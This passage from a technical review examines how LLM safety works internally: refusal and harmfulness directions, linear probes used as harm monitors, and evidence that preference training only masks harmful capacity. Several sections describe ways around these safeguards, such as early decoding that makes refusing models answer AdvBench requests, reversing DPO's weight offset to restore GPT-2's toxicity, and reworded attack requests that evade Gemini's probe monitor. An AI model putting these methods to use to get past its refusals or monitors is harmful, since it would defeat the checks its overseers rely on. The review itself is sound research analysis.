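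Harmfulness directions for different categories also differ in how they affect the model's behaviour. In the reply inversion task, Zhao and colleagues took requests about hate, harassment and violence and subtracted the harmfulness directions of different categories from the hidden states. Subtracting the direction for the same category made the model answer "No" every time, as did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning had this effect in 32% of cases, and the average over all categories in 52%. A detector built on one average harmfulness direction will therefore miss some kinds of harm more than others, which may partly explain why Latent Guard performed so unevenly.

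Some of what researchers call the refusal direction may be little more than tone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an autoencoder with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time, to compare 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers. The refusal direction split into features for hedging, official language, politeness, apology and the usual opening of a refusal. Only the feature that produces the opening word had a causal effect. None of these refusals were responses to harmful requests, so refusals of harmful requests may break down differently. The result still supports Zhao and colleagues' view that the refusal direction mostly encodes how a reply begins.

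Refusals of harmless requests don't fit these findings neatly. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment and lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68% to 20% by removing one direction. However, the model's representations of harmless requests it refused lay among those of requests it answered. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, they lay with those of refused harmful requests just before the reply. The studies may disagree because they used different models and prompts. If not, models can refuse without the signal that marks their refusals of harmful requests, and a weak refusal signal would not by itself show that a model is about to comply.

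## Whether harmfulness probes detect harm or wording

Harmfulness probes, which predict whether a request is harmful, are highly accurate on data similar to their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained them on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, and accuracy on held-out prompts exceeded 98% in every case.

The harmful prompts used to train a probe come from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, and the two collections differ in wording as well as in harm. Researchers test the probe on prompts held out from the same collections, so a probe that has learned only the difference in wording will pass the test.

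A probe that detects wording instead of harm would flag "How do I kill the lights?", which is harmless but contains an alarming word. It would miss "How can I get my grandmother to sign over her house without noticing?", which describes fraud in everyday words. Most test sets contain too few prompts of either kind to reveal these errors.

To see how far words alone would get, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which never sees a hidden state. It adds up how strongly each word in a prompt points to the harmful collection:

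$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{prompt})} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs. If "bomb" is 50 times as frequent in the harmful prompts as in the harmless ones, each "bomb" adds $\log 50$ to the total. Counting single words and pairs of words gave accuracies between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes may still have reached 98% without relying on word frequency, but if word counts do nearly as well, that score is no evidence that a probe detects harm.

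### New datasets and rewritten prompts

Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. For testing, the harmless prompts came from Dolly, and the harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. Alpaca and Dolly are both sets of ordinary instructions. The table gives the range of accuracy (%) across the seven models.

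| Harmful training prompts | Held-out prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

They summarise the fall in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but it was much larger on the harmful prompts (56 to 99 points) than on the harmless ones (4 to 21 points).

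HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so an accuracy near zero means that the probe classified almost all of them as harmless. Guessing would give 50%, so something in the training data must have made the probe systematically wrong. One cause may be grammar, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench mostly contain instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would score well in training and then classify most AdvBench prompts as harmless because they are phrased like Alpaca's.

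The next experiment supports this kind of explanation. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with innocent ones and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, trained on the original prompts, recognised only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the innocent versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Vocabulary also mattered, as the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words.

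The rewrites show convincingly that phrasing can trigger these probes. The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence because the same probes tended to classify anything unfamiliar as harmless. A probe with that bias scores well on harmless paraphrases regardless of what it has learned. A fairer companion test would reword harmful content while keeping it harmful.

The hidden states may still contain information about harm despite these results. When harm and phrasing always occur together in the training data, a classifier will use whichever separates the examples more easily. Phrasing seems easy to use, since probes on the first layer of three of the models, where little processing has taken place, already scored 94% to 98% on familiar data. On AdvBench, probes on the middle layers scored 8 to 14 points higher than those on the first layer but still missed more than half of the harmful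 prompts.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. The models did not make the same mistake as the probes, and the conclusion is probably right, although a model could also classify the prompts in these four collections by their alarming words.

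### Test prompts that share their alarming words

XSTest is a better test because it pairs harmless questions with harmful ones built from the same words. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with a question about how to kill a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models using XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. He sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping matching prompts together, and always tested a probe on a group left out of its training.

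He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, he trained the same kind of classifier on the text alone. The best version used counts of three- to five-character sequences and reached 0.728. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the text classifier in every group for every model, so they used information beyond what these counts could supply.

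Tsatsos then applied the probes to OR-Bench, which other people had written using a different method. It has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but that its moderation classified as safe.

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmful-sounding safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
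| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The advantage over text shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20, and for Llama it was too small to distinguish from chance. The probes responded to prompts that sounded dangerous, whether or not they were, but flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Some of the false alarms may be debatable, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation, but mislabelling would have to be very common to explain false alarms on a third of the prompts.

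On this evidence, a probe can detect more than vocabulary, and part of that additional signal is the appearance of harm. A question about how a famous poisoning was carried out and a request for help with a poisoning share a topic and a scenario as well as the word "poison", and a classifier that counts words captures topic and scenario poorly.

One way to hold the topic fixed is to compare statements that differ by a single "not". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, did this with demeaning claims about groups of people and the negations of those claims. Their probes needed no labels. They used contrast-consistent search, which appends "Yes" to a statement to make $x^+$ and "No" to make $x^-$, then trains a probe $p$ on the hidden states to minimise

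$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term makes the scores for "Yes" and "No" add up to one. The second pushes the smaller score towards zero, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The probe is trained without labels for which statements are harmful, so it cannot learn the quirks of a harmful collection from them.

The word "not" occurred in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so it was almost useless as a clue. Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models and included a second dataset in which some pairs were rewordings. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated harmful from safe statements with 75% accuracy or better, compared with only 1.6% of layers in smaller models.

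As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" and looked at how far the probe contradicted itself. Writing $\bar{x}$ for the harmful version of a safe statement $x$, they computed

$$\text{CI} = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-)$$

which is high when the probe accepts both versions or rejects both. In the larger models, the control differed from the datasets with real negation by 0.322 on average. Between the two real datasets, the average difference was only 0.073. The probes therefore responded to what "not" does in the sentence, which is hard to explain by topic or by single words.

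This removes the vocabulary problem more thoroughly than XSTest does, but only for statements. The probes may have separated false claims from true ones, because a demeaning claim about a group is false as well as harmful, and contrast-consistent search began as a way to find what a model represents as true. Success on statements may therefore not carry over to requests, such as the one about the grandmother's house, which are neither true nor false. Even in the larger models, accuracy was below 75% at most layers, where guessing gives 50%.

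### Harmfulness probes trained on base models

A probe's success on a chat model does not show where its signal came from. Safety training may have created a representation of harm that the model uses to decide what to refuse. Or pretraining on human writing may have already produced one, and safety training only connected it to refusals. If safety training created the representation, a probe trained on the base model should detect little more than wording, and its weights should not work on the chat model.

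Tsatsos's results favour pretraining. All four of his probes came from base models, and they clearly beat the text classifier on XSTest. He then applied each probe, without retraining it, to two models derived from its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on text from its larger model R1. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

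The probes kept working even though the hidden states had moved. Tsatsos computed a harmfulness direction, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt, and found that it had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between base model and successor. In the reasoning models, 38 other directions, built in the same way from labels unrelated to safety such as prompt length, rotated by comparable amounts. Further training therefore seems to rotate directions in general, rather than the harmfulness direction in particular.

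There is a simple prediction for what a rotation should cost. If the harmful and harmless prompts form two equal round clouds, their separation in units of spread is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A probe whose direction is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of that separation, which is 82% for 35 degrees. On the reasoning models the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of what a newly trained probe could achieve, 6 to 16 points more than the angles predict. A probe is blind to any movement at right angles to its weights, and part of the rotation probably went that way. AUC also hides small losses. A probe with an AUC of 0.93 that loses 12% of its separation still has an AUC of about 0.90.

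So the signal existed before safety training, and the chat models kept it in nearly the same form. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model to comply hardly changed its harmfulness score. It also limits what a harmfulness probe can reveal about a model that refuses. Finding the signal there isn't evidence that refusal training suppressed anything, because the signal would look much the same if that training had never happened. (Shrivastava and Holtzman found that probes for the refused answers themselves often transfer from base models too.)

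The argument has two weak points. First, base models aren't entirely free of safety training, since, as Tsatsos notes, earlier work had found structure related to refusal in them. Second, the shortcuts are present before safety training. Wang and colleagues' probes recognised 33% to 47% of AdvBench on base models and 34% to 43% on the matching chat models. A probe's transfer therefore matters only to the extent that the probe detects more than wording, and on OR-Bench it sometimes detected very little more.

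Safety training may still make the signal easier for probes to detect. New probes trained on the chat models had AUCs 0.016 to 0.052 higher than the original probes had on the base models. For the reasoning models, the gain was 0.003 to 0.026.

### More varied training data and more layers

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful collection and one harmless one, fewer than anyone building a real detector would use. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary chat, and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. David and Fomin work at Zenity, a security company with an interest in such detectors.

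Their plain probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.809 on HarmBench and 0.983 on AdvBench. Wang and colleagues' probes on the chat version of the same model had recognised at most 29% of HarmBench and 42% of AdvBench. The variety of the training data probably explains part of the difference, and the choice of measure another part. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for flagging a prompt, so a probe can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones and still score all of them below its threshold.

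In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues' near-zero accuracies may therefore overstate how much information their probes had lost. But a bad threshold is still a failure for someone who has to decide which requests to block. When David and Fomin allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts, the plain Llama probe caught 24% of the HarmBench prompts.

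The proposed improvement is to follow the user's request with a short instruction asking the model to classify the request, and to apply the probe at the end of that instruction. On average, this raised AUC by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma 4, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5, whose AUC was already near the maximum. An instruction to sort inputs into meaningless classes called A and B worked about as well (3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points). Naming the real classes, malicious and benign, helped when the false-alarm rate was held at 1%, raising the share of HarmBench that the Llama probe caught to 45%.

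The A/B result shows that the gain doesn't come from attack vocabulary in the instruction, which contains none. David and Fomin argue that this rules out trigger words as the source of the gain, but Wang and colleagues' objection concerns words in the users' requests, which stayed the same. The harmless prompts in the main comparison also came from ordinary chat and instruction sets, so the test hardly covers innocent requests that sound harmful, where Tsatsos's probes failed. David and Fomin say they don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness. Their results show better ranking on unfamiliar collections but do not separate harm from wording.

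Another possibility is that a single layer holds too little. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a detector called SIREN that combines all layers. It works in four steps:

1. Average the hidden states over all tokens of the text, separately for each layer.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keep only the dimensions with the largest weights.
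3. Give each layer $\ell$ a weight $\alpha_\ell = (f_\ell - f_{\min})/(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$, where $f_\ell$ is its probe's score on validation data.
4. Join the weighted dimensions from all layers into one long vector and train a small neural network on it.

Jiao and colleagues scored SIREN by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged. Across seven benchmarks, SIREN averaged 85.6 to 86.7, depending on the underlying model. Guard models built on the same four models, such as Llama Guard 3, averaged 70.7 to 83.4. On Qwen3-4B, the best single layer reached about 79, so combining layers added roughly 8 points.

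The comparison favours SIREN, because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks. They also tested it on one unseen collection, Think, which contains the written-out reasoning of other models. SIREN beat the larger guard models there by 11.2 points on average, which is real evidence that it generalises. Using more layers makes a better detector, but these results don't establish whether it detects harm or wording. SIREN was compared with guard models and single layers, which doesn't show how well a detector based on word counts would do on the same texts, and a detector that averages over every token has ample information about vocabulary.

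### Probes as monitors for a deployed model

Google now uses probes of this kind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. A probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it takes almost no computation compared with running a second language model over every request. Cybersecurity is difficult for a detector that relies on wording, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary.

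Kramár and colleagues addressed this by training the probes on both real attack requests and harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a past breach happened. Cybersecurity experts assembled the harmless requests. The table lists error rates in percent for a plain linear probe, the probe design they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier.

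| Error | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Flags a harmless cybersecurity request | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Misses a short attack request | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Misses one inside a very long prompt | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Misses one spread over several turns | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Misses one that a model has rewritten | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

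Of these studies, the one in the second row best addresses the wording objection. Even its plain linear probe caught 86% of short attack requests while flagging only 11% of harmless cybersecurity requests. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding safe prompts, but the datasets aren't comparable, and his probes had trained on only 450 prompts. Expert-written requests can still differ in phrasing, because people ask how a breach happened and how to carry one out in different ways, so it would be useful to also test a classifier that sees only the text.

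Long prompts defeat the plain probe for a simple reason. It scores every token and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

An attack request of 20 tokens inside a prompt of 900,000 contributes about 0.002% of that average. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. Taking a maximum can cause false positives, because a long harmless text has many windows and any one of them might score high. A simpler probe that kept the maximum of a moving average caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

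When attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one request in a thousand is an attack, then among a million short requests the selected probe would catch about 914 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe alone for clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide.

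The last row of the table comes close to the companion test that the innocent rewrites lacked, because it changes the wording but keeps the harm. Another model rewrote the short attack requests, and Kramár and colleagues checked that the replies to the new versions were still harmful. The selected probe's miss rate rose from under 9% to over 42%, so much of what it had detected must have been in the original wording. But the miss rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason about what a request means, also rose, from 9% to 21%. This suggests that the rewriting made the harm itself harder to recognise, and that the probe's dependence on wording explains only part of its increase.

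## Harmful content found inside safely answering models in 2024

A harmfulness probe can show that a model represents a request as dangerous, but not whether it has begun to compute an answer. Two studies from 2024 were among the first to look for the withheld content itself. One generated the opening of each reply from an early layer and found that harmful replies became more common. The other examined the weights of a model trained to avoid toxic language and found that the parts that produce toxic words had barely changed. Later work has weakened some of each study's claims.

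### Early decoding

In early decoding, the researcher takes the hidden state at an early layer for the last token before the reply and copies it to the final layer. The model then generates the first token of its reply without using the layers in between. This is in effect a logit lens reading, except that the model then continues the reply from that token.

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, used the technique to find where in the network a model's refusals arise. If they arise in later layers, a reply that bypasses those layers might contain what they would have blocked. The researchers gave requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, kept those each model refused (169 for Llama and 157 for Vicuna), and applied early decoding to each of the first five layers.

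Three people judged each reply, from a pool of 1,933 recruits. A reply counted as "safe" if it declined the request, and as "harmful" if it gave some of the requested information or looked very likely to go on to do so. "Not informative" covered replies that were incoherent or only repeated the request.

Early decoding produced more harmful replies than normal generation in both models, especially Vicuna. It also produced more uninformative replies, because skipping so many layers makes the text less fluent. The paper shows the rates for each layer only in a bar chart without printed values.

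Some increase in unsafe replies was likely whatever the early layers contained, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only requests whose normal reply most raters had judged safe. Changing the run could hardly make those replies safer. The raters also often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.324 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The paper also leaves unclear which Llama model the raters judged. The text describes one trained with human feedback, but the chart labels it "Llama 2 13b hf", without the word "chat" that marks this version elsewhere in the paper. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that the models they studied refused every unmodified AdvBench request, which is hard to reconcile with only 169 refusals out of 500. If the raters judged the base model, its results have no bearing on safety training. Vicuna's developers trained it on 70,000 conversations shared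 by users, so it probably learned to refuse by imitation.

The main experiment used Llama 2 13B chat and 100 rewritten AdvBench requests, about a tenth of which had become harmless in the rewriting. Another language model judged whether each reply began to answer the request or showed willingness to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that Llama answered 39% of the requests with normal decoding and 40% with early decoding from layer 25, the most effective single layer. The rate rose to 56% only when they counted a request as answered if early decoding from at least one layer after the 13th produced an answer.

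They infer that different layers contain safeguards against different requests. But counting any layer gives each request 13 more chances, since they tested every second layer from 15 to 39. Suppose that every request answered normally is also answered from at least one of those layers. The increase then comes from 17 of the 61 refused requests. If each refusal has an independent probability $p$ of turning into an apparent answer at each layer, then

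$$1 - (1-p)^{13} = \frac{17}{61}, \qquad p \approx 0.025$$

A 2.5% chance per layer that the disruption stops the model from refusing, or that the judge makes a mistake, would therefore explain the whole increase. Random disruption would also affect different requests at different layers, just as safeguards against particular requests would. 17 out of 61 is 28%, which does not fit the paper's claim that early decoding recovers harmful information "most of the time".

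### Suppressed answer or unfinished computation

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that early layers encode harmful information and that safeguards activate in later ones. However, early decoding supplies only the first token of the reply, and the full network, including the later layers, generates the rest. Two sample replies in the raters' instructions open with the stray fragments "tery." and "publicly." and then become fluent. One gives a harmful plan and the other is a refusal. The harmful plan is evidence that the full model can still produce such a plan after an odd opening, but not that an early layer already contained it.

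There is also little reason to expect an answer so early in a 40-layer network. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) points out that every chat prompt ends with the same template tokens, so the vector for the last token starts out identical for harmful and harmless requests. Information about the request can reach that token only through attention in later steps. The paper also finds that the middle layers matter most for recognising malicious requests.

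Another measurement in *Who's asking?* supports this. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built one steering vector from statements about refusing and another from statements about complying. The two vectors pointed in very similar directions up to layer 7 and separated most clearly around layer 15. The researchers explain that the network has not fully processed the opposing meanings by layer 7. If so, it has probably not computed the answer to a harmful request by layer 5 either.

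Later studies disagree about where the safeguards are, but none of them places harmful content in the first few layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) looked for features that distinguish harmful from harmless text in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models across eight languages. It found no signal in early layers and the strongest in late ones. *DSCD* (2025), a method for reducing toxic output, located toxic layers mostly deep in the network. In two of its three models the safety layers were shallow, so the safeguards came before the harmful content rather than after it. *DANGERLENS* compared models that refuse similarly but were trained differently. The difference in the harmful concepts readable from their hidden states was near zero at the first layer and grew with depth.

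*Who's asking?* reports no control that could distinguish a suppressed answer from a disrupted refusal. Such a control would repeat early decoding with an early hidden state taken from an unrelated, harmless request. If the early layers contain a suppressed answer, the harmful request's own hidden state should lead to harmful replies more often than the harmless request's. If early decoding merely disrupts the start of the refusal, both hidden states should lead to harmful replies equally often.

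In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in models that accept images. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which a language model uses to write the reply. Taking the vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder made harmful replies more likely in all three models they tested. They attribute this to harmful information spread unevenly across the encoder's layers. But the encoder doesn't write replies, so it is unlikely to have held a suppressed answer. A simpler explanation is that the language model had learned to refuse when given normal image vectors and refused less reliably when given unfamiliar ones. Early decoding may disturb a text-only model in a similar way.

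### Toxic vectors in GPT-2's weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what a model's weights could still produce if triggered, whereas early decoding concerns what a model computes for a particular prompt. They used GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer base model, and wanted to remove its toxic language, such as swearing and insults.

They looked for it in the feed-forward networks, each of which consists of 4,096 units, or neurons. Each neuron has two vectors of weights, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For a hidden state $h$, the network's output is

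$$\text{FF}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot h)$$

The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the hidden state, and the function $\sigma$ turns that response into an activation $m_i$. The neuron then multiplies its value vector by $m_i$ and adds the result to the hidden state. The value vector is a fixed weight, so it exists whether or not a prompt activates the neuron.

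Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on hidden states from the last layer to find the value vectors that promote toxic words. They used 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights form a vector with the same number of dimensions as a value vector, so the two can be compared directly. Of the model's 98,304 value vectors, they selected the 128 with the highest cosine to the probe. Multiplying a value vector by the vocabulary's embeddings shows which words it makes more likely. Several of the selected vectors promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

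These vectors affect what GPT-2 writes. On 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, GPT-2's continuations had an average toxicity of 0.453, as measured by an automated detector. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer's hidden states lowered this to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's own vector lowered it to 0.245.

### The offset learned in preference training

Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. For a prompt $x$ with preferred continuation $y_+$ and rejected continuation $y_-$, it minimises

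$$-\log \sigma_s\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma_s$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred continuation more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the original model did.

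The dataset contained 24,576 pairs, and training converged after about 6,000. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Given the word "Holy", the original GPT-2 continued with a swear word, while the trained model wrote "cow, this is a great book!"

Training barely changed the weights. For every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, the cosine similarity between its values before and after training was above 0.99. But the activations of the toxic value vectors fell. Training had shifted the hidden states by a fairly consistent vector, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, and the shifted states matched the keys of the toxic neurons less well.

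This offset came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Ignoring changes in the activations themselves, the change in a feed-forward network's output is roughly

$$\Delta \text{FF} \approx \sum_i m_i\, \Delta v_i$$

Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but GPT-2's activation function gives them slightly negative values of $m_i$ instead of zero. Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that most value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. The negative activations reverse these movements, so thousands of them add up to a shift in the offset's direction. No single weight has to change much, and GPT-2 keeps most of its ordinary language ability. The researchers suspect that this pattern arises because DPO penalises departures from the original model. Other kinds of fine-tuning may leave larger changes in fewer places.

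The logit lens showed that, for 295 prompts that had originally led to a particular swear word, the word was much weaker in the trained model's intermediate layers. Someone who looked only at those hidden states might conclude that training had removed the content, but the vectors that write it were still in the weights. Failing to find an answer in the hidden states therefore doesn't show that the weights can't produce it. Intact weights also don't show that the model computes a hidden answer each time it gives a safe one. For the question about accountants, the equivalent of GPT-2's case would be a model that could produce a figure but never starts computing it on that prompt.

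Lee and colleagues tested whether the model had retained the capacity for toxic output by reversing the effect of training with a small edit to the weights. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. This is much stronger evidence than the cosines, because small changes in many weights can add up to a large change in behaviour. The closeness to the original 0.453 is less informative, since the strength of the edit was adjustable. Strengthening the neurons that promote swear words might also make any model swear more, whether or not it restores the original computation.

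The probe may also have influenced the result. Lee and colleagues used it to generate the toxic continuations for training, so DPO learned to avoid text produced with the same probe they later used to select the toxic vectors. Toxic text from another source might have led to changes elsewhere.

GPT-2 is also an easy case for retention, because swearing requires much less knowledge than a refused procedure does. It takes only a few common words, which a model needs to know to read ordinary text.

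### How much of the reduction the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the improvement comes from less active toxic neurons. (Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study, is also an author of this one.) They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they then set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe to their average values after training and left everything else unchanged. If quieter toxic neurons explain the reduction, this should reproduce most of it. The share explained is

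$$\frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{adjusted}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{after}}}$$

where $T$ is the average toxicity score. For GPT-2, this is $(0.545 - 0.465)/(0.545 - 0.210)$, or 23.9%. The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because this study used another toxicity detector.

| Model | Before training | After training | 256 toxic neurons adjusted | Share explained | Four groups adjusted |
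|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The rest of the reduction was spread across the network. After training, 52% to 58% of all neurons pushed hidden states less in the toxic direction than before, and the others pushed them more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that pushed less into four groups, by whether a neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Adjusting all four groups together (last column of the table) reduced toxicity more than training did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Reductions this large aren't surprising, because the groups contain more than half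 of all neurons and the researchers chose them for pushing less towards toxicity after training.

So the claim that training works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons is wrong for these models, most clearly for the larger ones. But this doesn't rule out the offset that Lee and colleagues found, because a shift in the hidden states can make toxic words less likely without going through the toxic neurons, just as subtracting the probe's vector did.

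Yang and colleagues also accept that the harmful capacity remains. They found that value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original versions in all four models, and they describe harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". For the three larger models, they infer this from how thinly the changes are spread. Their experiments reproduced the effect of training in the original models, whereas Lee and colleagues reversed that effect in a trained model and saw toxic behaviour return. Yang and colleagues also warn that a single probe may be too simple a measure of toxicity. When they tried three directions on GPT-2, the same value vector could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

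Toxic output doesn't seem to depend on a fixed set of vectors. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) found that amplifying toxic vectors quickly made text more toxic, but suppressing them did not reliably make it less toxic, and suppressing more of them sometimes raised toxicity again. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) argues from experiments on GPT-2 and a small Qwen3 model that combinations of non-toxic vectors can rebuild toxic content after the toxic vectors are removed.

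Being able to rebuild the toxicity direction from the remaining value vectors is weak evidence by itself. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in a space of only 1,024 dimensions, so after a few dozen are removed, the rest can almost certainly be combined to give any direction, including directions for things the model never learned. *GloSS over Toxicity* provides better evidence because the model still produced toxic text with the suspected vectors suppressed.

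## Predicting refused answers with linear probes

Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for the answers to particular questions. They chose questions answered by a single number so that they could compare a probe's prediction directly with the refused answer. The 2024 studies of toxic language instead looked for words that a model had learned to avoid.

For countries and occupations, the predictions often correlated strongly with the refused figures, so the hidden states must contain information about those figures. It is much less clear whether the models already contained the figures or only produced them when prompted.

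### Questions about four types of entity

Shrivastava and Holtzman compiled 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations from a US Department of Labor database, 2,282 political leaders from 1989 to 2023, and 1,000 invented names. For each type, they asked about 11 to 14 attributes, such as average IQ, divorce rate or hours of sleep. They tested gemma-2-9b-it, gemma-2-2b-it and Yi-6B-Chat. On average the models refused 63% of the questions, but the rate varied greatly between attributes. The table gives examples of refusal rates in percent.

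| Question about | Attribute | gemma-2-9b-it | gemma-2-2b-it | Yi-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Average IQ | 78.8 | 96.4 | 58.1 |
| Countries | Population | 0.0 | 82.9 | 1.4 |
| Occupations | Criminal record | 99.8 | 99.9 | 16.6 |
| Occupations | Average IQ | 80.2 | 84.1 | 22.4 |
| Occupations | Percentage of women | 10.3 | 100.0 | 6.7 |
| Occupations | Yearly income | 0.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
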